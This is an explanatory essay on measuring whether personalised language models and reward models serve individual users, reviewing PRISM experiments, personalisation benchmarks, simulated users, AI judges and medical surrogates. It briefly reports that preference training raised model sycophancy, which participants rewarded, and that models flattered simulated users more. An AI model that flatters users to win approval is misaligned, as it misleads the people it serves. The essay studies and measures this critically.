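Participants wrote a prompt, saw a reply from each of four models and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and said how much they would pay per week for each. They did this four times, on different topics.

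The personalised model won the opening choice in 31.8% of trials, the pooled model in 28.5%, the generic model in 22.0% and the prompted model in 17.7%. The prompted model's poor result may not apply to stronger models with better prompts. The table compares the personalised and pooled models on the main measures, with p-values for the difference between them corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Measure | Personalised | Pooled | p-value |
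|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite opening reply | 31.8% | 28.5% | 0.054 |
| Odds of being ranked first, relative to the generic model | 1.70 | 1.60 | 0.31 |
| Rating out of 100, relative to the generic model | +5.8 | +4.3 | 0.035 |
| Weekly payment, relative to the generic model | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 0.052 |

Both models clearly beat the generic one, so training on people's preferences worked. The extra benefit of training on the participant's own preferences was small, and only the ratings gave reasonably clear evidence for it.

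The measures agreed only moderately with each other. On average, 65% of them had the same model on top for a given participant and topic. Ratings and payments agreed most often, at 72.3%. What people said matched how they behaved, such as which model they wrote to first, only about 30–39% of the time. Even the ranking and the ratings, which participants gave within minutes of each other, had the same model on top only 68.8% of the time. With that much inconsistency and only four trials per participant, the data can't show which participants benefited from personalisation.

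### How much of the lead was length and flattery

Opening replies from the personalised and pooled models averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Participants tended to pick longer replies, so Kirk and colleagues repeated their analysis accounting for length.

For the opening choice, the personalised model's odds relative to the generic model fell from 1.46 to 1.14, and the pooled model's fell from 1.31 to 1.02. The gap between the two models hardly changed because their opening replies were equally long. But in the ranking after the full conversation, both models' odds ended up at 1.19. In the ratings, the personalised model's lead over the pooled one shrank from about 1.5 points to 0.7.

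The researchers take the personalised model's remaining lead over the generic model as a sign that individual tailoring has benefits beyond longer text. The pooled model is a better comparison because it also learned from PRISM preferences. Against that model, the evidence for tailoring is weak after adjusting for length. The adjustment may go too far, though, because some people do want longer replies and a personalised model should learn that.

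Sycophancy is a similar problem. Training on preferences raised it by half a point on the ten-point scale, and the personalised model had the highest average of the four, at 3.09. Participants tended to reward sycophancy, so some of that model's success probably comes from a weakness most people share.

The experiment also lacked a useful control in which participants talked to a model using another participant's block of numbers. The personalised and pooled models differed in their training objective as well as in the personal numbers, so even a clear lead for the personalised model would not have proved that the personal information was responsible.

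### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies' results are similar, although one found no gain from personalisation and the other found a small one. When participants' preferred opening reply came from either the personalised or the pooled model, it came from the personalised model 52.7% of the time. In the full rankings, the estimated chance that a participant placed the personalised model above the pooled one was 51% (interval 49% to 53%). An effect this small would be easy to miss when predicting choices. Chen and colleagues also found that personal information added almost no accuracy on PRISM.

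Reward Basis Decomposition only reweights the output of a fixed reward model, while Kirk and colleagues trained the language model itself, which could learn preferences that a weighted sum would miss. That difference may explain the small gain, as may the difference in training objective.

Neither study shows that people want the same things. Kirk and colleagues point out that a pooled model can adapt to individuals through the questions they ask. If people who ask about religion tend to want a certain kind of answer, the model can learn this without information about who is asking. PRISM's short replies also left little room for differences in style, while Ana's letters leave more.

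Still, these results are a reason to be cautious about Ana's ten-point lead. Suppose the true gain from personalisation averages zero across users, with a standard deviation of three points. Partial pooling would then reduce the estimate for Ana from ten points to about 1.6. The three-point standard deviation is an assumption, and letters may allow for larger gains than short chats. But a developer who expects large gains should have evidence for them from users like Ana.

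### Matching models to people

Another way to find out whether a personal model has captured something individual is to see if people can recognise whose it is. *Rigorous idiography* describes a simple statistical test for this kind of task, the method of derangements. Its original use was in psychotherapy, where therapists tried to match diagrams of how patients saw their world to the patients themselves. For Ana, it could work like this:

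1. Fit personal models to Ana and three colleagues who use the assistant for similar work.
2. Take ten requests that none of the four wrote, and have the assistant write 16 replies to each.
3. Record each model's highest-scoring reply to each request, which gives four sets of ten replies.
4. Shuffle the sets and ask someone who knows all four people, but hasn't seen the models' choices, to assign one set to each person.

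There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign four sets to four people, so a judge who guesses has a 1 in 24 chance, or about 4.2%, of matching all four. Getting exactly three right is impossible, because the last set would then have to be right too. A guessing judge gets two or more right 29% of the time, so that result is weak evidence.

With more people, four correct matches are still enough for a p-value below 0.05. This seems odd, but a guesser gets one match on average however many people there are, since each of n people has a 1 in n chance of a correct match. The number of ways to get exactly k matches among n people is

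$$\binom{n}{k} D_{n-k}$$

where D is the number of derangements, meaning arrangements in which nothing is in its right place. With six people, there are 15 ways to get exactly four matches and one way to get all six, out of 720 arrangements. The chance of four or more is therefore 2.2%. In one study that *Rigorous idiography* reviews, a therapist matched all 19 of her clients in a drug treatment programme to maps of their beliefs.

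The four people could also try to pick out their own sets. If they guess independently, the chance that all four are right is 1 in 256. But 1 in 24 is the safer figure, because each person may have a fixed idea of which set is theirs, such as the one with the shortest letters, and there are 24 ways the models could happen to line up with those ideas.

Ana can't get strong evidence by herself from four sets, because she has a 1 in 4 chance of picking her own by chance. Repeating the task with new requests doesn't help much, because if she always picks the set with the shortest letters, and her model happens to favour short letters, she will be right every time. To bring the chance down to 1 in 20, she would have to pick her own set from 20 people's.

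People may find it difficult to tell whether a model fits them in particular. Kirk and colleagues asked participants which opening reply felt most personalised to them. The personalised model had no significant advantage over the pooled one (p = 0.22), although 71% of participants said they could tell the models apart. In 79.4% of trials, the reply that felt most personalised was also the participant's favourite, so people who say a reply feels personalised may often just mean that they like it.

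The matching test also depends on who takes part and what clues they have. Almost anyone could tell a lawyer's model from a teenager's, so models of Ana's colleagues make better comparisons than models of strangers. The developer should remove names and unusual words that identify a person. The result applies only to the judge and the four models tested, and a correct match doesn't show that Ana approves of her model's choices. If it always picked the curtest letter, her colleagues might recognize it at once, but she might still refuse to send the letter.

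## Reading benchmark averages

Most people who consider a personalised assistant will have no test of their own to go on, only a published average. Suppose a benchmark with 100 users reports that personal models were 1.8 percentage points more accurate than a general model. In this invented benchmark, 70 users gained 6 points and 30 lost 8:

$$\frac{70 \times 6 - 30 \times 8}{100} = 1.8$$

The average would be the same whether every user had gained 1.8 points or ten had gained 18 and the rest nothing. Adding users doesn't distinguish these cases. With 1,000 users in the same proportions and 60 held-out pairs each, the average would be accurate to within about 0.6 points, but 300 of those users would still be worse off.

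The average is useful to a company that has to switch personalisation on for everyone or for no one, provided the company counts a point lost by one user the same as a point gained by another. It is also the best forecast for someone we know nothing about. If Ana, the invented user, resembles a random member of this group, she has a 70% chance of gaining and a 30% chance of losing, but she can't tell from the average which will happen.

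Medicine has the same problem. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* gives the example of cortisol, a stress hormone, which is higher on average in people with mood disorders. But a study that followed 30 individuals found that the link between mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person. The average may not describe most people if they fall into two or three distinct groups, as the users in the invented benchmark do.

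### Finding hidden losses

Counting the users who did worse can be badly misleading. Suppose each user has 60 held-out pairs and the two models disagree on 30% of them, as Ana's two models do. If all 100 users truly gained 1.8 points, the personal model would still look worse for about 35 of them by chance. If 70 gained and 30 lost, as above, it would look worse for about 37, which is almost the same count even though 30 users were truly worse off.

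The spread of the measured gains is more revealing. When two models disagree on a share d of a user's n pairs, chance alone gives that user's measured gain a standard deviation of about √(d/n), which is 7.1 points here. If all 100 users had the same true gain, their measured gains would have a standard deviation of about 7.1 points. If the average hid losses for 30 of them, it would be about 9.5, and 100 users are enough to tell these apart. With only 15 held-out pairs per user, the median for the PRISM participants in Eldagla and colleagues' study, the figures would be 14.1 and 15.5, too close to distinguish. A benchmark with so few judgments per person can't rule out hidden losses even if its developers look for them.

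### When group patterns fail to describe individuals

An average gain summarises the right quantity, which is the difference that personalisation made for each user. Inferring how one person's preferences work from patterns across people is riskier. In the chronic-pain study that van der Krieke and colleagues cite, patients who had more pleasant events also tended to have more unpleasant ones (a correlation of 0.50), perhaps because some led busier lives. But within a patient, days with more pleasant events tended to have fewer unpleasant ones (an average correlation of −0.25).

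A process is ergodic if a snapshot of many people at one moment shows the same statistical pattern as a long record of one person. The psychologist Peter Molenaar used the mathematics of ergodic processes to argue that group results apply to individuals only under strict conditions. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) describe two of these conditions in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*. Homogeneity means that the same process governs everyone, and stationarity means that the mean and variance of the process stay the same over time. Ana would violate homogeneity if she weighed brevity against candour differently from other users, and stationarity if her taste in letters changed over the ten weeks.

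These conditions often don't hold. The five-factor model of personality, for example, comes from correlations across people. When researchers analysed each person's repeated answers separately, the number of factors and how they related to the questions differed from person to person.

Fisher and colleagues measured the gap in six existing datasets containing repeated measurements of people's mood, symptoms or heart activity. They treated each dataset as a grid with a row for every occasion and a column for every person. Correlating two variables across a row gives a group result for that occasion, and correlating them down a column gives a result for one person. The table shows four of their nine comparisons.

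| Variables | Average correlation across people | Average correlation within a person | Standard deviation between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Positive and negative mood, in people with depression | −0.26 | −0.33 | 0.28 |

Over all nine comparisons, correlations varied 2.1 to 4 times as much between individuals as between group snapshots. Comparing the individual results with chance is more informative than this ratio, because every snapshot contains the same people and so the snapshots are bound to resemble each other. The correlation for someone who supplied 130 ratings would be within about 0.07 of the true value, so a standard deviation of 0.23 across individuals must mostly reflect real differences between them.

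*Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* highlights fear and avoidance as one of the more striking cases. The two were positively correlated across the group at every time point, but a few individuals seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid. Assuming a bell curve, the figures in the table imply that about one person in six would show no link or a negative one.

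### How much does carry over

The same data give some support to the view that many group findings apply to individuals. The average within-person correlation closely matched the group correlation in four of the nine comparisons and had the same sign in all nine. So a complete reversal, as in the chronic-pain study, may be fairly unusual.

Fisher and colleagues also found that individual and group means agreed for 14 of 15 variables. This is weaker support, because the agreement largely follows from arithmetic. In a full table, the average of the row means equals the average of the column means, however much the people in it differ.

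The reply is stronger for reward models. The study of Reward Basis Decomposition found that most of what predicts one user's choices seems to be shared with other users. But a general model's success with other people is not evidence that Ana shares their weights.

Researchers can test whether a group pattern carries over to individuals with the ergodicity information index, which Daza describes as one way to choose between individual and group designs. A researcher estimates a network of associations between the variables for each person and another for the whole group, then measures how much detail from the individual networks is missing from the group network. Some loss is inevitable because individual networks are noisy. To judge whether the loss is large, the researcher can compare it with the loss for simulated people who all share the group's network, apart from random error.

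The index needs many repeated measurements of the same variables from every person. Choices between replies to different prompts don't provide this, and neither do personal rubrics like Ana's, since each user rates different items. Developers would have to ask all users to rate the replies they receive on the same few qualities, such as length and tone, over several weeks.

### Personalized RewardBench

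A personalisation benchmark can leave out people's own judgments of a model's replies. Ma and colleagues built Personalized RewardBench from LaMP-QA, a dataset of questions people had posted, along with their earlier posts. Each question has a rubric of about five aspects the person wanted an answer to cover. A language model wrote two replies of up to 100 words to each question, with the person's past posts in both prompts. The first prompt presented the rubric as what the person wanted to see, and the second as what the person did not want to see. Ma and colleagues label the first reply "chosen", although no user chose it.

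Five annotators divided the 2,830 pairs among themselves and scored every reply from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, helpfulness and fit with the rubric. They sent back replies from 156 pairs for rewriting, and 26 pairs needed a second round before a final checker approved everything. Because the annotators had not asked the questions themselves, they could confirm that a reply covered the rubric but not that the person who asked would have preferred it.

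The benchmark has only one question per user, so a model gets each person either right or wrong, and nobody can estimate its accuracy for any one of them. One question also isn't enough to distinguish a user's lasting taste from a preference specific to that question.

The main test also leaves out the user profiles, so the reward model receives only the question and the two replies. Ma and colleagues reasonably explain that ordinary reward models haven't learned to use a person's history, and that simply adding it lowered their accuracy. But without information about the user, the test can't measure whether a model can personalise.

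The highest score, 75.94%, came from Google's Gemini 3 Flash on questions about lifestyle and personal development. The score is better evidence of how often a person's wishes coincide with what makes a reply good for anyone than of reward models struggling with personalisation. Ma and colleagues present it as evidence of the struggle, though they use the same overlap to explain why models without profiles beat chance. In their example, a bored PhD student asks whether to tell the supervisor, and the "chosen" reply recommends an open conversation with the supervisor. A model can pick that reply without knowing the student, because the other one suggests changing the research topic and never answers the question.

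Two details make the top score harder to interpret. The paper says in one place that Gemini 3 Flash wrote the replies and in another that Qwen2.5-32B generated the benchmark. If Gemini wrote them, the top scorer was judging its own writing. The replies also differ in style. A simple classifier that saw only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", picked the right reply 61% to 65% of the time. On arts questions it reached 65.0%, about the same as GPT-5.1's 65.5%. The paper's conclusion that there is no stylistic shortcut to exploit therefore seems too strong. These results don't show that GPT-5.1 relied on style, however, because the classifier had trained on the benchmark's own pairs and GPT-5.1 had not.

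The most useful result, which the headline omits, is that Gemini 3 Flash picked the right reply 98% to 99% of the time when it received the rubric and the profile. So a strong model can apply a clear statement of what someone wants from a particular answer, and the hard part is finding out what the person wants. This is a good reason to have Ana write down her five items. Ma and colleagues also trained a model to predict the rubric from a person's earlier posts. Reward models given these predictions were often more accurate than they were without a profile, and that improvement is more relevant to personalisation than the 75.94%.

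The paper's comparison of six reward models provides little support for its claim that the benchmark faithfully predicts how useful a reward model will be in practice. One of the six, InternLM2-1.8B, came last on the benchmark but second both at choosing the best of 16 replies and at training a language model. The benchmark's rank correlations with performance on these two tasks were 0.26 and 0.37, and with only six models a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

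### PersonalRewardBench and a small average gain

PersonalRewardBench has almost the same name but is a very different test. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* builds it from Chatbot Arena and PRISM data, using the users' own choices as labels. The test pairs are the last 30% of each test user's judgments, so they come after the ones a model can learn from.

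The benchmark's weakness is that it has little data from each person. The filters reduced Chatbot Arena from 33,000 pairs by 13,383 users to 1,338 pairs by 131 users, with a median of seven pairs each. The PRISM users have a median of 22. The published percentages imply that the Arena test set has 284 pairs from 89 users. With only about three pairs per person, it is almost impossible to tell which users a method helped.

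SynthesizeMe writes a short persona for each user from their earlier choices and gives it to the model that predicts their later ones. Adding personas to a fine-tuned reward model changed its accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.7 percentage points, depending on the dataset and model size. The largest gain was on Chatbot Arena, where accuracy rose from 71.5% to 72.2%, or two more correct pairs out of 284. The paper reports that such gains are within the margin of error.

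The personas contain only a little information about the individual. An AI judge rated 56% of those written by the largest model a strong match for the user's own stated preferences. It gave the same rating to about 46% of personas paired with a random user's statement.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal on this benchmark. Three earlier personalised methods scored between 54% and 61%, while the fine-tuned reward model without any personal information scored between 62% and 71%. A new method could therefore beat all three by several points and still score below the non-personalised model.

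*P-GenRM*, which infers a persona and scoring criteria for each request, beats the non-personal model. Its reported average improvement over the previous best results is 2.31%. The table gives its accuracy on each half of the benchmark with underlying language models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Data and model size | No personal information | With SynthesizeMe personas | P-GenRM |
|---|---|---|---|
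| Chatbot Arena, 8 billion | 67.2% | 69.8% | 72.7% |
| Chatbot Arena, 70 billion | 71.1% | 72.1% | 73.4% |
| PRISM, 8 billion | 63.3% | 62.8% | 65.3% |
| PRISM, 70 billion | 63.4% | 63.7% | 66.2% |

The gains on PRISM are more convincing than those on Chatbot Arena. P-GenRM's lead over the better of the other two columns is about 2.5 standard errors in both PRISM rows, but one or less in both Arena rows. These errors come from five runs and may not reflect how much the result would change with other users.

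P-GenRM also reasons at length before it scores a reply, and was trained to do so on examples written by a stronger model, so it might just be better at judging replies in general. In an experiment close to the control needed to test this, the system scored replies using only the preferences of eight similar users, and accuracy fell from 72.7% to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and from 65.3% to 57.7% on PRISM. The person's own history therefore seems to matter, although some of the drop may be because the borrowed preferences came from different conversations.

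The paper usefully goes beyond the average by sorting PRISM users' preferences into clusters and reporting accuracy for each, which ranged from 58% to 75%. But a typical cluster had 105 samples, so chance alone would give the cluster scores a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. The observed standard deviation was 4.0, so these results don't show that the method works better for some clusters than for others. They also don't show that it works equally well for everyone, because each cluster score is an average over people.

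### Five questions about a personalisation result

1. **How many judgments did each user give?** The number that matters is the held-out judgments per person, not the total. A benchmark with thousands of pairs and three per user can compare methods, but it can't say whom they help. Around 60 per user, from 100 users, would be enough to reveal losses as large as those in the invented benchmark.

2. **Who labelled them?** The users' own choices are the best evidence. Annotators working from a rubric can check whether a reply meets it, but not whether the person would like the reply. Simulated users need separate checking, since they can reproduce a group's ranking of models and still get individuals' rankings wrong.

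3. **How much do the results vary between users?** A paper should give the spread of gains and say how much of it chance would produce. Dong and colleagues report accuracy for each user as well as the average, and measure how often each one agrees with the majority. In one dataset, agreement ranged from 33% to 93% across eight simulated users, so a single average would have described them poorly. In another, five people who compared summaries all agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time, and personalisation had little to add.

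4. **How many users did it make worse?** Speelman and McGann (2020), in *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data*, argue that researchers should examine how many individuals show an effect before applying it to people in general. For personalisation, that includes how many show the opposite effect. The raw count needs correcting for chance, and accuracy is not the only thing that can suffer. Dong and colleagues found that fitting reward models to individual users lowered their scores on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%.

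5. **What was the baseline, and how much room did it leave?** The comparison should include a strong general model tuned on the same kind of data. Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between such a model's accuracy and the person's own consistency. For Ana, the general model gets 65% and her accuracy ceiling is somewhere around 82% to 90%, so personalisation could add 17 to 25 points at most. For a user whose choices the general model already predicts almost as well as her consistency allows, even a perfect personal model would show almost no gain.

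## Using simulated users, AI judges and other people as stand-ins

Some evaluators use a stand-in to save time. Ana, the invented user, takes more than two weeks to judge 60 pairs of replies at her usual pace. An AI judge can do it in minutes and repeat the work whenever the developer changes the model. Others use a stand-in because they have only old logs and can't reach the people who wrote them. The stand-in may be an AI judge that reads a description of the person and predicts which reply she would prefer, a simulated user that also writes her side of the conversation, or another human who answers for her.

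A stand-in is a model of the person, so it needs the same evidence as a personal model: it must agree with the person on fresh pairs more often than a general model does. The general model predicts 65% of Ana's choices, so a stand-in that also matches 65% adds nothing about her. One that matched 82% would predict her choices about as well as her own answers from two weeks earlier.

The stand-in should also get its information from somewhere other than the target. If Ana's profile wrongly lists formal letters as a preference and both the assistant and the AI judge read it, the assistant will write formal letters and the judge will approve of them. Such mistakes may be common. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 language models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set them tasks such as choosing a gift for the person or describing their apartment.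 An AI judge found that 35% to 49% of each model's claims about the people rested on a stereotype or on nothing. The tasks invited the models to invent details, so a plain summary of Ana's messages would probably contain fewer false claims.

Developers of simulated users mean several things by fidelity. *UserArena* (2026), a benchmark for simulated shoppers, distinguishes five levels. One is whether the simulator makes the same next decision as the real user from the same state, and the highest is whether simulated sessions reproduce the overall outcomes of real ones. Of these two, only matching individual decisions would show that a simulator can judge replies for Ana. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) uses an AI judge to check whether a simulator follows each of the real user's criteria. A simulator could pass that check and still choose differently from the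 user whenever two criteria conflict.

### The PRISM-X simulation

Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment on returning PRISM participants, with GPT-4o playing each person. It received the participant's demographic details, their description of how an AI should behave, and their statement of personal values. In one version, it read the four conversations that the participant had held and ranked the four language models. In the other, it received only the instruction for each topic, held its own conversations with the models, and ranked them. After excluding trials with technical errors, the researchers compared 1,855 trials from 497 people.

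For the group comparison, they used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. It gives each language model a positive worth, and the chance that a model comes first is its worth divided by the sum of all four. The worths from simulated and human rankings correlated at 0.99 when GPT-4o read the real conversations and at 0.98 when it held its own conversations, but each correlation compares only four models. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it also ranked the pooled model ahead of the personalised one, whereas people slightly preferred the personalised one.

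For individuals, the researchers used Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs, and if the simulator and the person put C pairs in the same order and D in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for random ones. If two rankings of four items differ only in the order of one pair, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The benchmark is the tau between each person's ranking and the order implied by the same person's ratings. The second row of the table converts tau into a share of pairs, ignoring ties.

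| | GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | GPT-4o, holding its own | The person's own ratings | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's tau | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Pairs of models in the same order | 61% | 56% | 79% | 50% |
| Same favourite model | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% | 25% |

The odds Kirk and colleagues report imply that people ranked the personalised model first in about a third of trials. Always predicting that it was the favourite would therefore have done about as well as the simulator that held its own conversations.

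A stand-in can easily match a group without matching its members. A program that guessed each person's favourite at random, in the group's overall proportions, would reproduce the group's totals almost exactly but get only about 27% of individual favourites right.

People gave their ratings and rankings in the same session, so the human benchmark isn't a true retest. Memory probably raised the agreement between the two measures, while the change of scale probably lowered it. Still, the simulators fell so far short of the benchmark that a better one is unlikely to change the conclusion.

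Some of the individual errors came from position bias. The four models appeared in random order, so without bias each position would have been ranked best in about 25% of trials. People slightly favoured the last position, ranking it best 28.6% of the time. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it ranked the first position best 33.8% of the time and the last 15.0%. When it held its own conversations, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. Random ordering largely cancels this bias in the group's totals, but the bias still distorts individual rankings. Showing GPT-4o each set in several orders and averaging the results would probably have reduced these errors.

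The simulated users also talked differently from real ones. They tended to raise familiar policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while only real people brought up abortion or events after GPT-4o's training. An AI grader rated the simulated users' messages 2.3 out of 10 for naturalness on average, compared with 7.3 for real people's, and 3.4 for sycophancy towards the assistant, compared with 1.2. The models were also more opinionated, more specific and more sycophantic when they talked to simulated users. A simulated Ana would therefore test the assistant on requests the real Ana wouldn't make, and the replies would differ from those she would get.

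Kirk and colleagues simulated users by prompting GPT-4o, now an old model, with a profile. They describe this method as widely used but relatively naive, so their results don't show what a better simulator could do.

### Newer simulators tested on individuals

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate method on 32 trained annotators. For each task, an annotator chose between two replies 100 times, with "neutral" as a third option. The annotators then watched replays of their sessions and explained their decisions aloud. A language model received up to eight of a person's choices, sometimes with these explanations, and predicted 60 others.

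The recommended version, which used eight examples with explanations, correctly predicted 58.1% of judgments about harmlessness and 55.8% about helpfulness. These results were 9.9 and 5.8 percentage points better than those of the same model without examples. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked this version from 64 combinations by its score on the same held-out judgments.

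As a control, the researchers also gave the model another annotator's examples. Averaged over all versions, a person's own examples were better by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness, so the method learned something specific to the person. But the method wasn't significantly better than always predicting the person's own most frequent answer. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the method was right about 36% of the time. He and colleagues point out that a majority rule would always be wrong in these cases, but guessing randomly among three answers would be right 33% of the time.

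The method worked worst for annotators who often disagreed with others, the people who most need a personal target. Among the ten annotators who did both tasks, its accuracy for a person on one task hardly correlated with its accuracy for the same person on the other (0.18). Ten people is a small sample, but Ana's developer shouldn't assume that a stand-in tested on letters also works for advice. There was no retest, so nobody knows how close the method came to the annotators' accuracy ceilings.

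Giving a model far more information about a person doesn't necessarily make it much better at predicting their answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of Twin-2K-500 participants in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, to those of "digital twins", language models given each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Accuracy was one minus the average gap between the model's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. The twins scored 0.748, models given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and models given no information about the person scored 0.734.

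Even random answers scored 0.629, so this measure makes any method look good. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues also correlated the twins' answers with those of the people they represented. The average correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic models and 0.08 for the models without personal information. The extra answers carried a little information about how people differ.

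### Judges who are not the user

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used real conversations from a public log that identifies users only by a disguised internet address, so three paid annotators and five AI judges stood in for the users. In their first task, they looked at 3,969 pairs of a fact about a user and a new request, and decided whether the fact should affect the reply. The annotators said yes about 20% of the time, and the AI judges 40% to 60%. Average agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.43 between annotators, 0.60 between AI judges, and 0.30 between an annotator and an AI judge.

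They then compared personalised replies with generic ones on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference. The annotators' average was 3.18, and they rated 54.6% of the personalised replies no better than the generic ones. The AI judges' averages ranged from 3.41 to 4.02, and their ratings correlated with the annotators' average at only 0.11 to 0.38. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI judges are unreliable substitutes for human evaluation. That seems right, but the annotators' ratings correlated with each other at only about 0.33, so they were not a reliable standard either. The paper says the user should ideally be the judge.

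Llama 3.3 gave the most inflated ratings, but its ratings also correlated most strongly with the annotators'. Inflation is much easier to correct than poor ordering, because a judge that inflates every rating equally can still put replies in the right order, and a few judgments by the user are enough to estimate the inflation.

The study also found that models that often wrote phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning" tended to reward such phrases when judging. The study tested only five models, so this is weak evidence, but it's a reason not to use the assistant's own language model as Ana's stand-in.

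To avoid needing a real user, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) invented 403 scenarios for *PERSEVALBENCH* in which the user's history determines the right answer. For example, a user first wants only online classes but later accepts a mix of online and in-person ones, so a reply that still insists on online-only classes is wrong. Judges had to decide whether a reply used the history properly, used too little of it, or used something that no longer applied.

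On 100 of the scenarios, two human annotators recognised 76% of the errors on average and objected to 5.5% of the good replies. The best of the four AI judges with published results recognised 68% of the errors but objected to 26% of the good replies. The annotators were much better than this judge at noticing that a reply had ignored a preference (94% against 64%), but worse at noticing that it had used one that didn't apply (56% against 70%). When AI judges compared two replies side by side, they picked the right one 89% of the time, but when they scored each reply separately, the right one scored higher in only 63% of pairs. A developer who uses an AI judge for Ana should therefore have it compare replies.

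Itzhak and colleagues checked their AI judges against six graduate students, who judged coding answers in the role of a beginner or an advanced developer. On the original benchmark problems, the students agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time. These were relatively easy cases, because the researchers had filtered out long replies and those on which too few AI judges agreed. Agreement was lower on the eight of 32 comparisons that used personalised problems, and the researchers call that result inconclusive. The large shift they found on personalised problems therefore rests on AI judgments that people haven't confirmed.

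### Why outsiders' agreement is not enough

Suppose five outside judges understand perfectly what people in general like. They will agree with each other on every pair, but if general taste predicts 65% of Ana's choices, they will agree with her on only 65%. Adding a sixth judge would not help, because averaging removes only the errors that judges don't share. The AI judges in Zhang's study, for instance, agreed with each other more than the annotators did, partly because they all called too many facts relevant.

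Outsiders' agreement does count when the answer is in the text. Sun and colleagues had one person label 400 claims without seeing the AI judge's verdicts, and the two almost always agreed on whether the evidence supported a claim (a kappa of 0.90). An AI judge could probably check a similar item on Ana's rubric for her, "The answer comes in the first two sentences". It is much less likely to judge correctly whether a letter "sounds like me and not like a brochure".

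### Relatives who decide for patients

Doctors have long relied on stand-ins for patients who can't speak for themselves, often asking a relative to decide as the patient would have. This standard is called substituted judgment. Researchers test relatives' accuracy by asking patients who can still answer which treatments they would want in a hypothetical illness, and separately asking the relatives to predict the answers. In 2006, David Shalowitz and two colleagues reviewed 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found that the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than others, nor were those who had discussed treatment wishes with the patient.

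Giving relatives acting as surrogates more information also did not significantly improve their accuracy in a randomised trial that Peter Ditto and colleagues published in 2001. The surrogates either read the patient's written instructions or discussed them with the patient before making predictions. A likely reason is that surrogates' predictions resemble their own wishes more than the patient's, as Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found the same year. A colleague who judges letters for Ana could easily substitute their own preferences for hers.

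The relatives' 68% accuracy should be compared with a baseline and a ceiling, just as a reward model's score should. William Smucker and colleagues reported in 2000 that the most common choice among elderly patients predicted an individual's choice as well as the patient's own surrogate did. Patients also change their answers, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. If 75% of answers stayed the same on a retest, the ceiling would be between 75% and 85%, so relatives would fall 7 to 17 points short of it, compared with 32 points short of 100%.

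Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. It would use survey data to estimate which treatment a patient with certain characteristics would most likely want. A common objection is that statistics about similar people don't reflect the patient's own reasons. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model adapted to the patient's own writings and past decisions. A study could validate it with people who can still answer:

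1. Volunteers choose treatments for a set of hypothetical illnesses, and choose again some weeks later.
2. The researchers keep these answers out of the data that the predictor uses.
3. They compare its predictions with those of relatives, with the most common choice, and with a version that knows only demographic facts.
4. They count unwanted treatment and wrongly withheld treatment separately, because these do different kinds of harm.

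The demographic version is an important comparison because 500 answers improved the digital twins so little. Even a predictor that passed might be wrong about what the same people would want once they were ill. Following volunteers as they become ill would help, but it can't cover patients who have permanently lost the ability to answer.

### Correcting a stand-in with a few of Ana's judgments

Ana can still answer, so her developer doesn't have to trust a stand-in's verdicts as they are. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many verdicts from a stand-in with a few from the person. It uses the few to measure the stand-in's average error, then corrects the rest:

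$$\text{estimate} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{stand-in's average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction}}$$

Here y is Ana's verdict and f is the stand-in's. Each is 1 if the judge prefers the personal model's reply and 0 if the judge prefers the general model's. The stand-in alone judges N pairs, and Ana and the stand-in both judge another n pairs.

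Suppose the developer wants to know how often Ana prefers the personal model's highest-scoring reply to the general model's. The developer collects 660 pairs of these replies, asks Ana to judge a random 60, and asks an AI to judge all 660. The table shows the 60 pairs that both judged.

| | AI judge prefers personal | AI judge prefers general |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana prefers personal** | 32 | 4 |
| **Ana prefers general** | 10 | 14 |

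On these pairs, the AI judge chose the personal model's reply 42 times (70%) and Ana chose it 36 times (60%), so the judge's rate was ten points too high. On the other 600 pairs, the judge chose the personal model's reply 66% of the time. Subtracting ten points gives an estimate that Ana would choose it 56% of the time.

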